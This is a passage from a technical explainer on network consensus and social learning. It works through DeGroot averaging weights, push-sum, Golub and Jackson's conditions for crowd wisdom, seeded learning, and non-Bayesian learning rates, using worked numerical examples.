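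On a random network of 50 nodes and 200 links, cutting the error tenfold takes about 78 rounds with maximum-degree weights, 44 with a close relative of the Metropolis rule that omits the "1 +", and 22 with the optimised weights. The optimised weights' advantage over the maximum-degree weights can be far larger when a single link joins two tightly knit groups, since the maximum-degree rule gives that link no more weight than any other. However, computing the optimised weights requires knowing the entire network, and the computation must be redone whenever the network changes. Many of the optimised weights are also negative, so an agent can move away from a neighbour's belief.

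On the star, the optimal weight is 0.4 on each link, which leaves the hub with a weight of −0.2 on itself. If the hub started at 62 and all three leaves at 42, the hub would move to 38, lower than anyone's estimate. A machine computing a mean can use these weights, but the hub is no longer averaging in DeGroot's sense because one of its weights is negative.

**Sinkhorn scaling** starts from existing weights. It divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. Each step disturbs the sums fixed by the previous one, but by less and less. If every entry is positive, the matrix converges to a doubly stochastic one. In the left-hand star matrix, the column sums begin at 7/4 for the hub and 3/4 for each leaf, and the scaling converges to a weight of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.293, on each link. The method changes the original weights only by a common factor for each row and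 each column, so it keeps as much as possible of people's choices about whom to trust.

All of these methods take the star to 50 kg, at different speeds:

| Method on the star of four | Weight on each link | Hub's weight on itself | Second-largest eigenvalue magnitude | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 8.0 |
| Sinkhorn scaling | 0.293 | 0.121 | 0.707 | 6.6 |
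| Maximum-degree | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 5.7 |
| Optimised | 0.400 | −0.200 | 0.600 | 4.5 |

No doubly stochastic weights on this star converge faster than the maximum-degree rule, because the hub has a total weight of only 1 to share among three leaves. The equal-neighbour group is faster, at 3.3 rounds, and converges to 52.4.

### When links run one way

With one-way links, agents can't just match each other's weights, and sometimes no doubly stochastic weights exist. Gharesifard and Cortés (2009), in *Distributed strategies for generating weight-balanced and doubly stochastic digraphs*, give an example with four agents. Agent 1 listens only to agent 2, agent 2 only to agent 3, agent 4 only to agent 1, and agent 3 to both 1 and 4. This network is strongly connected but has no doubly stochastic weights. Agent 4 must give agent 1 its entire weight. The weights given to agent 1 must sum to one,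 so agent 3 would have to give it nothing, which amounts to cutting the link between them.

The exact condition comes from Birkhoff and von Neumann's theorem that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matrices in which each agent gives all its weight to one agent and receives all the weight of one agent. The links in each of these simpler matrices form separate cycles that together include every agent exactly once, where an agent that listens only to itself counts as a cycle of length 1. Gharesifard and Cortés therefore conclude that a strongly connected network admits doubly stochastic weights, with a positive weight on every link, if and only if every link belongs to some set of separate cycles that covers all the agents. Their example network fails this condition because the link from 3 to 1 lies only on the cycle 1, 2, 3, which leaves out agent 4, and agent 4 has no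 link to itself.

The same condition determines whether Sinkhorn scaling works on a matrix with zeros. If it holds, scaling finds doubly stochastic weights that are positive on exactly the network's links. The condition fails in the four-agent network, where scaling drives agent 3's weight on agent 1 towards zero. In the limit, the weights are still doubly stochastic, but the network becomes a ring in which each agent copies the next and beliefs oscillate forever.

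The remedy is to let agents listen to themselves. Gharesifard and Cortés prove that any strongly connected network admits doubly stochastic weights once enough agents may do so, and they give a procedure that the agents can run themselves. Put a weight of 1 on every link. Any agent whose incoming links carry more in total than its outgoing ones adds the difference to its smallest outgoing weight and tells the agent at the other end. In the example, agent 1 has 2 coming in and 1 going out, so it raises its link with agent 2 to 2. That leaves agent 2 out of balance, and it raises its link with agent 3 to 2. Now everyone balances, with totals of 2, 2, 2 and 1. Agent 4 adds a weight of 1 on itself to match the others, and all agents divide by 2:

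$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

All rows and columns sum to 1, and agent 4's self-weight makes the network aperiodic, so the group will agree on the plain mean.

### Push-sum: the average without the weights

A group can also get the plain average without doubly stochastic weights, by measuring the distortion its weights cause and dividing it out. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke introduced this method, called push-sum, in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* (2003). They designed it for networks in which computers contact each other at random, but it also works on fixed links.

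Each agent holds a running sum, which starts at its own reading, and a companion number, which starts at 1. In every round it splits both numbers in the same proportions among the agents that hear it, possibly keeping a share for itself, and then adds what it receives to what it kept. Its estimate is the sum divided by the companion. Since agents hand over everything they don't keep, the sums always add up to the total of the readings and the companions always add up to *n*. Uneven links still give some agents a larger share than others, but the share is the same for both numbers in the long run. If agent *i* ends up with a share $\pi_i$ of everything, its sum tends to $\pi_i \sum_j x_j(0)$ and its companion to $\pi_i n$, so the ratio tends to the plain mean whatever $\pi_i$ is.

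Take Golub and Jackson's aperiodic three-agent network, which agreed on 21.6 metres from the lake readings although their mean is 20. No doubly stochastic weights fit its links, since agent 2 gives all its weight to agent 1 and agent 3 gives all its weight to agent 2, so agent 1, who listens to both, would have to ignore agent 2. For push-sum, numbers travel from speaker to listener. Agent 1 passes everything to agent 2, agent 2 sends half to agent 1 and half to agent 3, and agent 3 passes everything to agent 1:

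| Round | Sums | Companions | Estimates (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 18, 12 | 1, 1, 1 | 30, 18, 12 |
| 1 | 21, 30, 9 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 14, 30, 18 |
| 2 | 24, 21, 15 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 24, 14, 30 |
| 5 | 24.75, 22.5, 12.75 | 1.125, 1.25, 0.625 | 22, 18, 20.4 |
| 10 | 24, 23.81, 12.19 | 1.19, 1.22, 0.59 | 20.2, 19.5, 20.5 |
| Limit | 24, 24, 12 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 | 20, 20, 20 |

The agents' sums never agree. Agent 3 ends up with half as much as the others, and its companion value is also half as large. The method requires each agent to know how many others receive from it. This is easy for computers that address their messages and harder for a transmitter that broadcasts to whoever is in range.

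Push-sum also avoids the slowdown on the star of four. If every agent splits both numbers equally among itself and its neighbours, the estimates converge to 50 kg and the error eventually halves each round. This is as fast as under the equal-neighbour weights, which led to 52.4 kg.

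## When does a growing crowd reach the truth from a single round of evidence?

Even if the four people on the dock agree on the exact mean of their readings, they will typically miss the canoe's weight by 4 kg. If nobody can take another reading, the group can improve its estimate only by growing. Golub and Jackson worked out which networks let a crowd's estimate become more accurate as it grows.

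In their 2010 model, each agent gets one independent signal, and the crowd grows only after beliefs settle. The signals lie between 0 and 1 and can follow any distributions whose mean is the truth, as long as their variances don't fall below the floor.

### The largest influence

Each opening belief is the truth plus an error $e_i$. Since influences sum to 1, the consensus is the truth plus $\sum_i s_i e_i$. That error is zero on average whatever the weights are, so everything depends on its variance. If $v$ is the largest variance of any signal and $s_{\max}$ the largest influence, then

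$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i s_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2 \;\le\; v \sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; v\,s_{\max}\sum_i s_i = v\,s_{\max}.$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the consensus misses the truth by more than $m$ is at most $v\,s_{\max}/m^2$. So if the largest influence $s_{\max}$ goes to zero as the crowd grows, the consensus converges in probability to the truth.

The converse also holds. The variance is at least the floor times $s_{\max}^2$, so if some agent has a tenth of the influence in ever larger networks, the variance never falls below a hundredth of the floor. The chance of a noticeable miss then can't go to zero, because the error is bounded and its variance would go to zero too. A sequence of networks is therefore wise if and only if its largest influence goes to zero.

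The same bounds apply to a finite group. If readings are typically off by 6 metres and the most influential agent has 4% of the influence, the consensus is typically off by 0.24 to 1.2 metres.

Golub and Jackson point out that the network alone settles the matter, so a sequence is wise for every distribution of signals they allow or for none. Independence is essential, however. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives the variance of the consensus as $s\Sigma s^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances between signals. If all signals have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, this comes to

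$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i s_i^2\Big),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of only 0.1, readings that are typically 6 metres out leave an error of at least 1.9 metres in a crowd of any size, under any weights.

The crowd need not be connected, however. If it splits into two halves that never speak to each other, and each half weights its own members equally, each settles on the mean of $n/2$ readings. Both means converge to the truth as $n$ grows, so the halves end up agreeing. The general theorem covers such crowds by requiring the largest influence in every closed group to tend to 0, where the influences within each group sum to 1.

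### Doubly stochastic weights and full connection

Primitive doubly stochastic weights give every agent an influence of $1/n$, so a growing sequence of such networks is always wise. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) shows that in a group of fixed size, weights that give uniform influence maximize the chance of learning.

A crowd can be wise without doubly stochastic weights, though. Suppose *n* people stand in a line, and each uses equal-neighbour weights to average their own belief with those of the people beside them. The two people at the ends average two beliefs and everyone else averages three, so each end person has influence $2/(3n-2)$ and each of the others has $3/(3n-2)$. These influences are unequal, but they all go to zero as *n* grows. With 100 people, the variance of the consensus is about 0.2% above that of the plain mean.

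Full connection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a growing crowd to be wise. A ring in which each agent weights itself and its two neighbours equally is doubly stochastic, so it is wise even though each agent hears only two others, however large the ring. Suppose instead that everyone hears everyone, but each agent puts half its weight on agent 1 and spreads the other half evenly over the whole crowd. All agents agree after one round, and agent 1's influence is $1/2 + 1/(2n)$. If individual readings are typically off by 6 metres, the consensus is typically off by about 3 metres, whether the crowd has a hundred members or a million.

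### A star that grows

The star from the previous section shows how much depends on the weights when the links stay the same. Its influences follow from a fact about any group of agents *B*. Summing the equation $s = sW$ over the members of *B* and cancelling the weight they give one another leaves

$$\sum_{i \in B}\sum_{j \notin B} s_i w_{ij} = \sum_{i \notin B}\sum_{j \in B} s_i w_{ij}.$$

In words, the weight that *B* gives to outsiders, counted in proportion to the givers' influence, equals the weight that outsiders give to *B*, counted the same way. Let *B* be the hub alone. If the hub gives a total weight of $b$ to the leaves and each leaf gives $a$ to the hub, then $s_{\text{hub}}\,b = (1 - s_{\text{hub}})\,a$, so

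$$s_{\text{hub}} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With equal-neighbour weights, each leaf gives the hub weight $a = 1/2$ and the hub gives the leaves a total weight of $b = 1 - 1/n$. The hub's influence is then $n/(3n-2)$, which falls towards 1/3 as $n$ grows. With Metropolis weights, every link carries $1/n$, so $a = 1/n$ while $b$ is unchanged, and the hub's influence is $1/n$, the same as each leaf's.

The Metropolis star is slow, however, because each leaf now keeps a weight of $1 - 1/n$ on its own belief, and that weight is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. The table assumes a typical reading is off by 8 kg.

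| People | Equal-neighbour: hub's influence | Typical error | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold | Metropolis: hub's influence | Typical error | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.357 | 3.3 kg | 3.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 kg | 22 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 2.7 kg | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.8 kg | 229 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 2.7 kg | 3.3 | 0.001 | 0.25 kg | 2,301 |

The hub in the Metropolis star weights everybody equally, so it holds the exact mean after one round and keeps it. The leaves are slower because each moves only $1/n$ of the way towards the hub in a round. They would reach the mean in the second round if they copied the hub then, but a DeGroot agent can't change its weights. In a star of 100, a typical leaf is closer to the truth with equal-neighbour weights for roughly the first 110 rounds, and with Metropolis weights after that.

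Slow averaging also gives small departures from the rule more time to add up. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) identifies sensitivity to minor deviations as a weakness of the classic model. If every belief rose by an extra 10 grams a round, the whole crowd would drift up by 23 kg in the 2,301 rounds that the largest Metropolis star takes to reduce its disagreement. The equal-neighbour star would drift by about 33 grams before its disagreement had fallen as far.

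The formula also shows that the hub's influence depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. If each leaf gives the hub 1% of its weight and the hub gives the leaves a total of 2% of its own, the hub still has a third of the influence. Golub and Jackson use a star of this kind to show that a crowd can fail to reach the truth even as the weight each leaf gives the hub shrinks to zero, so long as the weight the hub gives the leaves shrinks at the same rate.

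### Popular agents

With two-way links and equal-neighbour weights, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of people they hear. Golub and Jackson conclude that such a crowd is wise exactly when the largest of these numbers becomes negligible relative to their sum. Someone who hears everyone has an influence of one divided by the average number of people heard. If that average stays at 20, the influence is 1/20 however large the crowd gets. It vanishes only if the other members' average number of contacts also grows without limit.

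*Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) applies this to a standard model of network growth in which newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links. The crowd is wise when a person's chance of attracting a newcomer is proportional to their number of links, even though hubs form, but not when the chance rises faster than proportionally.

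### Prominent groups

Without two-way links and equal weights, counting contacts is not enough, so Golub and Jackson look for small groups that influence everyone. A group is prominent in *t* steps if every outsider's belief after *t* rounds gives some weight to the group's initial beliefs. A family consists of one group from each network in the sequence. It is uniformly prominent if, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, every outsider in each network gives that network's group a weight of at least $\alpha$ after *t* rounds, where *t* may differ between networks. If a uniformly prominent family has bounded size, the crowd is not wise.

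Since influence satisfies $s = sW$, it also satisfies $s = sW^t$. Each outsider places a total weight of at least $\alpha$ on the group *B* in $W^t$, so $s_B \ge \alpha(1 - s_B)$, which gives $s_B \ge \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If the group has a bounded number of members, at least one of them therefore has influence that doesn't vanish as the crowd grows.

If five pundits together get a tenth of everybody's attention, they hold at least 1/11 of the influence. When readings are typically off by 6 metres, the consensus of a million people is then typically off by at least 24 centimetres, whereas the plain mean of their readings would typically be off by 6 millimetres.

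Golub's survey *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) states that a crowd is wise if and only if no prominent family has bounded size. The "if" direction holds because $W^t$ converges to a matrix whose every row is $s$. An agent who keeps a fixed share of the influence as the crowd grows will therefore, after enough rounds, have nearly that weight in everyone's belief, which makes that agent a prominent family of one. But the number of rounds needed may grow with the crowd, so Golub regards the result mainly as a quick way to rule wisdom out.

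### A leader whom almost nobody hears

Another of Golub and Jackson's examples shows how long the wait can be. Agents stand in a line, and each puts most of its weight on the agent before it and the rest on the agent after it. The first and last agents have nobody beyond them, so they put that part of their weight on themselves. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, a line of four looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/4 & 0 & 0 \\ 3/4 & 0 & 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3/4 & 0 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 0 & 3/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

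Agent 1 has only one listener besides itself, but it has the most influence. Each agent has three times the influence of the next one in the line, because the next agent gives it a weight of 3/4 and gets only 1/4 in return. In a long line the influences are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. If readings are typically off by 6 metres, the consensus is typically off by 4.2 metres, however many agents join the end of the line.

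The column sums of this matrix are 3/2, 1, 1 and 1/2. In a line of a million agents, every column except the first and last would sum to 1. So even if almost every column sums to 1, as double stochasticity requires, this guarantees nothing about influence.

Agent 1's reading needs $n - 1$ rounds to reach the last agent, so the order of the two limits matters. Bullo and colleagues reverse it by fixing a number of rounds *k* and letting the crowd grow. They call the sequence finite-time wise if the crowd's mean belief converges to the truth for every fixed *k*. This happens exactly when the largest column average of $W^k$ goes to zero for each *k*. On the line, no column of $W$ sums to more than 3/2, so no column of $W^k$ sums to more than $(3/2)^k$, and its average is at most $(3/2)^k/n$, which goes to zero as *n* grows. The line is therefore finite-time wise, although it is not wise in Golub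 and Jackson's sense.

A crowd can also be unwise after one round and wise after two. Suppose the agents in one half of the crowd weight everyone in that half equally and ignore the rest, while everybody in the other half copies agent 1, a member of the first half. After one round, the copiers all hold agent 1's raw reading, so the mean belief carries half of agent 1's error however large the crowd is. After two rounds, the copiers hold the first half's mean, and the crowd is wise. Bullo and colleagues argue that what a crowd believes after a finite number of rounds is often more relevant than its eventual consensus, because larger crowds usually take longer to get close to consensus.

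### Conditions that guarantee wisdom

Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions on the weights are together enough for a growing crowd to reach the truth. Both concern families of groups, with one group for each crowd size. **Balance** applies to groups up to some size limit that grows without bound as the crowd does. For any family within the limit, the weight each group receives from outsiders must be at most a fixed multiple of the weight it gives them. **Minimal out-dispersion** requires small groups to spread some of their weight widely. There must be a number $q$ and some $r > 0$ such that any family of bounded size, with at least $q$ members in each group, gives a total weight above $r$ to any set whose share of the crowd tends to one, once the crowd is large enough.

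The argument cuts the crowd between the *k* most influential agents and everyone else. The weights running across the cut have to match when counted by influence, as they did for the hub and the leaves. The top *q* agents give at least *r* to the rest, so what crosses outwards is at least $r s_q$, where $s_q$ is the influence of the *q*-th agent. What crosses inwards comes from agents with influence at most $s_k$. By balance, the weight they give the top group is at most some constant $C$ times the weight they receive from it, which can't exceed *k*. So

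$$r s_q \le C\,k\,s_k.$$

Since influences sum to 1, we can choose the cut so that $k\,s_k$ goes to zero, and then $s_q$ does too. So fewer than *q* agents could keep any influence in the limit. But the lowest-ranked agent to keep some would have unboundedly more than the next agent down, which would violate balance.

Neither balance nor out-dispersion is enough by itself. The line satisfies balance, because the ratio across every cut is 3, but it fails out-dispersion, because the leading agents listen only to one another and to the next in line. Lopsided stars fail balance. A network can also be wise without meeting both conditions. The ring with equal weights is balanced and wise, but it fails out-dispersion, because the agents in any small stretch listen only to one another and to the agents at its two edges.

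Golub and Jackson acknowledge that these conditions are hard to check on an actual sequence of networks, and Golub reports that nobody has yet found conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret. He also leaves open how far the results extend to agents who don't combine beliefs by weighted averaging.

### When most of the crowd starts with no signal

All of these results assume that every agent starts with a signal. That is unrealistic for news of a new loan scheme or farming method, which most people hear about only when somebody tells them. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) instead gives signals to only a few agents, the seeds, and everybody else starts with no belief. Links run both ways. In each round, an agent takes the plain average of its informed neighbours' beliefs, including its own if it has one. An uninformed agent with no informed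 neighbours stays uninformed. Once everybody has a belief, the rule is DeGroot's with equal-neighbour weights.

Take seven people in a line, of whom only the first and the fourth have weighed the canoe. They read 42 and 60 kg.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | – | – | 60 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 60 | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 60 | – |
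| 3 | 45 | 48 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Limit | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

The mean of the two readings is 51. The group ends above it because person 4's reading had reached five people, counting person 4, before the averaging began, while person 1's had reached only two. If each person is weighted by how many people they hear, these two sets of people have shares of 14/19 and 5/19, which are exactly the two readings' weights in the limit. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately in general. Each seed's territory is the people nearer to it than to any other seed, and the seed's influence is close to its territory's share of links, with some leeway for people near the borders.

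Being heard by few people therefore no longer prevents someone from dominating the crowd. Banerjee and colleagues build a network in which nobody has more than three neighbours, so it easily passes the degree test. A tree in the middle branches outwards for *r* steps, and $3 \times 2^r$ evenly spaced spokes join its tips to a surrounding circle of $3^{r+1}$ people. For *r* = 20, the circle has about 10.5 billion people and the spokes are some 3,300 people apart.

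If ten randomly chosen people receive signals, almost certainly all ten are on the circle. The reading of the person nearest a spoke enters the tree first, then needs only about 40 rounds to cross it and come out along every other spoke. Meanwhile, the other readings are still moving along the circle one person at a time, so nearly everyone adopts the first reading before hearing any other. As *r* grows, the expected influence of the leading seed goes to 1, and the crowd loses the information in the other signals. The same network would have been wise if everyone had started with a reading.

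More realistic networks do better. Banerjee and colleagues show that if people link mostly to those near them, with a few random long-distance links, the expected variance of the consensus is at most a constant times $\sigma^2/k$, where *k* is the number of seeds. Extra seeds still help, although a fixed fraction of their information may be lost.

To see how large that fraction might be, the same researchers simulated their rule on the advice-sharing networks of 75 villages in Karnataka, India, which averaged 216 households each. They measured the loss by calculating how many signals, averaged equally, would be as accurate as the simulated consensus. With seeds placed at random, an average of 22.4% of the signals was wasted. The loss was larger in villages where the seeds' territories were more unequal, but neither the spread in people's numbers of contacts nor the second-largest eigenvalue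 predicted it. The simulations used real networks, but they don't show that villagers follow the rule.

Placing seeds close together increases the loss, which rose to 34.4% when 20 seeds were drawn from only three neighbourhoods. In a ring of 300 people with three seeds side by side, for example, the two outer seeds spread their readings around the ring in opposite directions, while the middle one, whose neighbours are both seeds, has an influence of at most 1%. The consensus is then about as accurate as the average of two readings.

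*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) responded to an earlier version of this work with a model in which agents also share how confident they are. Each agent combines its neighbours' beliefs by Bayes' rule as though they were independent, so a neighbour with little information gets little weight. A seed's influence then depends on its own signal and its position in the network, regardless of where the other seeds are. On the ring, all three neighbouring seeds would count equally and the group would lose none of their information. But these agents treat each repeat of a signal as new evidence, so they grow ever more certain, even when their conclusion rests on only three signals.

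## What must the network satisfy when evidence keeps arriving?

A group of fixed size can still reach the truth if its members keep observing. The conditions the network must satisfy depend on how the agents combine their beliefs.

### The rule and its four conditions

In the rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, agent *i*'s belief $\mu_i(t)$ gives each possible state a probability. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior $\hat\mu_i(t+1)$, which the agent averages with its neighbours' previous beliefs:

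$$\mu_i(t+1) = w_{ii}\,\hat\mu_i(t+1) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,\mu_j(t).$$

Each agent knows how likely its own signals are in each state, but doesn't need to know anything about the network or other agents' signals. Signals are independent from one round to the next, though different agents' signals in the same round may be correlated.

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that every agent learns the truth with probability 1 if the network is strongly connected, every agent gives its own posterior some weight, at least one agent starts with a positive probability on the truth, and no false state looks the same as the truth to every agent. The last condition is called **global identifiability**.

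Strong connectivity lets each agent's evidence reach all the others, which can't happen in the one-way pair. Evidence enters the group only through the self-weights $w_{ii}$. If these were all zero, every agent would ignore its signals, and the rule would just average the agents' initial beliefs. Positive self-weights also make the network aperiodic, so the theorem doesn't need to assume aperiodicity. The copying pair fails to learn under this rule because both agents ignore their signals, and it would fail even if their beliefs didn't oscillate.

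Only one agent needs a positive prior on the true state, because averaging spreads it to the others. An agent that gives a state zero probability can never raise it by Bayes' rule alone, but it can by averaging with a neighbour who gives that state positive probability.

### Seven agents, none of whom could learn alone

Jadbabaie and colleagues illustrate the theorem with seven agents in a one-way ring, where agent 1 hears agent 2, agent 2 hears agent 3, and so on until agent 7 hears agent 1. There are eight possible states, the true one and seven false ones, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_7$. Each agent sees either heads or tails in each round. Agent *i* sees heads with probability $i/(i+1)$ in state $\theta_i$ and with probability $1/(i+1)^2$ in all the others, including the true one. These probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4 for agent 1, and 7/8 and 1/64 for agent 7.

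So agent 4 can rule out $\theta_4$, but it can't distinguish the true state from the other six false states, however long it watches its coin. Every agent has the same problem with a different set of six. Together they can rule out all seven false states, and by the theorem each of them learns the truth. Suppose that only agent 4 initially considers the true state possible. Agent 3 gives that state positive probability after one round, agent 2 after two, and agent 5, the last to do so, after six.

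### Why beliefs end up on the truth

The proof is awkward because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities while averaging adds them. It helps to track one number, the sum of the logarithms of everyone's probability for the true state $\theta^*$, weighted by influence:

$$\sum_i s_i \ln \mu_i(\theta^*).$$

Averaging can't lower this sum, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and because $sW = s$. Bayes' rule raises it on average whenever an agent with some self-weight forecasts its next signal wrongly. The sum can't exceed zero, since no probability exceeds 1, so the expected gains must shrink to zero and every agent ends up forecasting its own next signal correctly.

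An agent can forecast the next signal correctly without believing the truth. In *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) give an example in which heads has probability 1/3 in the true state, 1/4 in a second state and 3/5 in a third. An agent that puts 16/21 on the second state and 5/21 on the third also forecasts heads with probability 1/3, although it gives the true state probability zero. But its forecasts of longer runs are wrong. For example, it gives heads, tails, tails a probability of 0.130, when the true probability is 0.148. Molavi and Jadbabaie prove that agents who follow the rule eventually forecast every finite run of signals correctly, which excludes mixtures like this one.

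Each agent's belief in any state that its own signals can expose as false therefore goes to zero. If agent *i*'s belief in a false state goes to zero and agent *i* gives agent *j* positive weight, then agent *j*'s belief in that state must also go to zero, since it is part of agent *i*'s average. The same holds for everyone agent *j* listens to, and in a strongly connected network this chain reaches every agent.

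### When the group can't tell two states apart

Global identifiability can fail even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the state. Jadbabaie and colleagues describe two agents who each see heads or tails in every round. In one state they always see the same side, and in the other they always see opposite sides. Anyone who saw both coins would know the state after one round. But each agent sees heads half the time in either state, so applying Bayes' rule to its own observations never changes its belief. If the agents begin with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for the first state, and each gives equal weight to its own belief and the other's, both move to 0.4 and stay there.

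The evidence is in how the two signals compare, but the agents exchange only beliefs, which don't reveal how the coins landed. So for each false state, at least one agent's own signals must have different probabilities in that state than in the true state.

A second paper from 2011, Molavi and Jadbabaie's *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning*, shows that learning fails without this condition. For a false state that nobody can expose, the sum of logarithms is never expected to fall, so the probability of that state can't go to zero, provided that somebody gave it positive probability at the start. The paper also weakens the condition on self-weights by letting some agents ignore their own signals, as long as the others can together expose every false state.

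### Averaging log odds

The 2012 theorem does not establish how fast agents learn the truth. Engineers working on sensor networks derived a speed by changing how agents average beliefs. *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate, 2014) analyses a rule in which each agent applies Bayes' rule to its signal, sends out the result, and then takes a weighted geometric mean of the beliefs it receives. For each state, the agent raises every probability to the power of the corresponding weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that its new probabilities sum to 1.

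To see why this helps, pick one false state $\theta$ and follow the log odds of the truth against it, $z_i(t) = \ln[\mu_i(\theta^*)/\mu_i(\theta)]$. Let $y_i(t)$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier agent *i*'s new signal is in the true state than in $\theta$. Bayes' rule simply adds $y_i(t)$ to the log odds. The geometric mean becomes an ordinary weighted average of log odds, and the rescaling drops out because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. So

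$$z(t) = W\big(z(t-1) + y(t)\big),$$

which is DeGroot's rule with fresh evidence added before every round. Writing out all the rounds gives

$$z(t) = W^t z(0) + \sum_{k=1}^{t} W^{\,t-k+1}\, y(k).$$

How fast this grows depends on how much a signal is worth on average. The measure is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, the expected value of $y_j$ when $\theta^*$ is the true state:

$$D_j(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} p_j(\omega \mid \theta^*)\,\ln\frac{p_j(\omega \mid \theta^*)}{p_j(\omega \mid \theta)},$$

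where $\omega$ runs over agent *j*'s possible signals. It is zero if agent *j*'s signals have the same probabilities in both states, and positive otherwise. Take agent 1 in the ring. In the true state it sees tails three quarters of the time, and each one multiplies the odds against $\theta_1$ by 1.5. Each heads halves them. The average change in log odds is $0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 = 0.131$, so the odds grow by about 14% per signal. Agent 7's signals are far sharper, with a divergence of 1.97 against $\theta_7$.

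In the long run a signal from agent *j* enters everybody's log odds with an average weight of $s_j$, and over many rounds the random parts cancel. Lalitha and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

$$\frac{z_i(t)}{t} \to \sum_j s_j D_j(\theta) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

This limit is the **rejection rate**. Every agent's belief in $\theta$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-Kt}$, where *K* is the influence-weighted sum of the divergences.

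### Learning without doubly stochastic weights

In a strongly connected network, every agent has some influence. Global identifiability means that for each false state, at least one agent has a positive divergence. The product of that agent's influence and divergence is positive, so the group rejects every false state, whatever the exact weights are. When the weights are doubly stochastic, the rejection rate is the plain mean of the agents' divergences.

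Changing the weights on the ring changes each agent's influence. Suppose the agents use the geometric rule. If every agent puts half its weight on itself, the weights are doubly stochastic and each agent has influence 1/7. If agent 1 instead puts 90% of its weight on itself while the others still put half on themselves, its influence rises to 5/11 and each other agent's falls to 1/11.

| False state | Divergence of the one agent who can expose it | Rounds to cut belief tenfold, equal influence | Rounds to cut belief tenfold, agent 1 keeps 90% |
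|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0.13 | 123 | 39 |
| $\theta_2$ | 0.67 | 24 | 38 |
| $\theta_4$ | 1.39 | 12 | 18 |
| $\theta_7$ | 1.97 | 8 | 13 |

Both groups learn. The lopsided group is slower to reject most of the false states but rejects the hardest one three times as fast, because it gives more influence to the agent with the weakest evidence. Other divisions of influence can make learning too slow to be useful. If agent 1's share were only 1%, cutting the belief in $\theta_1$ tenfold would take about 1,760 rounds.

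Under geometric averaging, a single agent who assigns the truth zero probability eventually makes everyone else in a strongly connected network do the same, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Lalitha and colleagues therefore require every agent to start with a positive probability on every state, whereas the arithmetic rule needs only one agent to start with a positive probability on the truth.

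In return, agents learn the truth faster under the geometric rule. Suppose two agents weight each other equally and both assign 1% probability to a false state. If one of them sees a signal twice as likely under the truth, its own belief in the false state falls to 0.5%. The arithmetic mean is then 0.75% and the geometric mean 0.71%. If the signal instead points the wrong way, its belief rises to 2%, and the means are 1.5% and 1.4%. The arithmetic mean therefore lowers belief in the false state less after a good signal and raises it more after a bad one. Lalitha and colleagues simulated both rules on a real coauthorship network of 5,835 physicists, divided into groups that could each rule out only one or two of the false hypotheses, and found that the geometric rule was much faster.

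All of this assumes that the true state doesn't change. The 2025 textbook *Social Learning*, by Matta, Bordignon and Sayed, describes agents who follow the traditional rules as stubborn. This is because, by the formula, the log odds after 1,000 rounds are about 1,000 times the rejection rate. If the state then changed, the group would need roughly another 1,000 rounds to undo them.

### Learning without aperiodicity

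The sum for $z(t)$ multiplies each round's evidence by a different power of $W$. Its long-run growth therefore depends on the average of those powers,

$$M_t = \frac{1}{t}\big(W + W^2 + \dots + W^t\big),$$

and this average settles down even when the powers themselves don't. Multiplying $M_t$ by $W$ on either side changes it by $(W^{t+1} - W)/t$, which goes to zero. Any limit $M$ of these averages must therefore satisfy $WM = M$ and $MW = M$. The first equation means that a round of averaging leaves each column of $M$ unchanged. The agent with the highest entry in a column can then listen only to agents with the same entry, who can listen only to others like them, so in a strongly connected network all the entries are equal. Every row of $M$ is therefore the same, and the second equation makes that row the influence vector. Aperiodicity appears nowhere in the argument.

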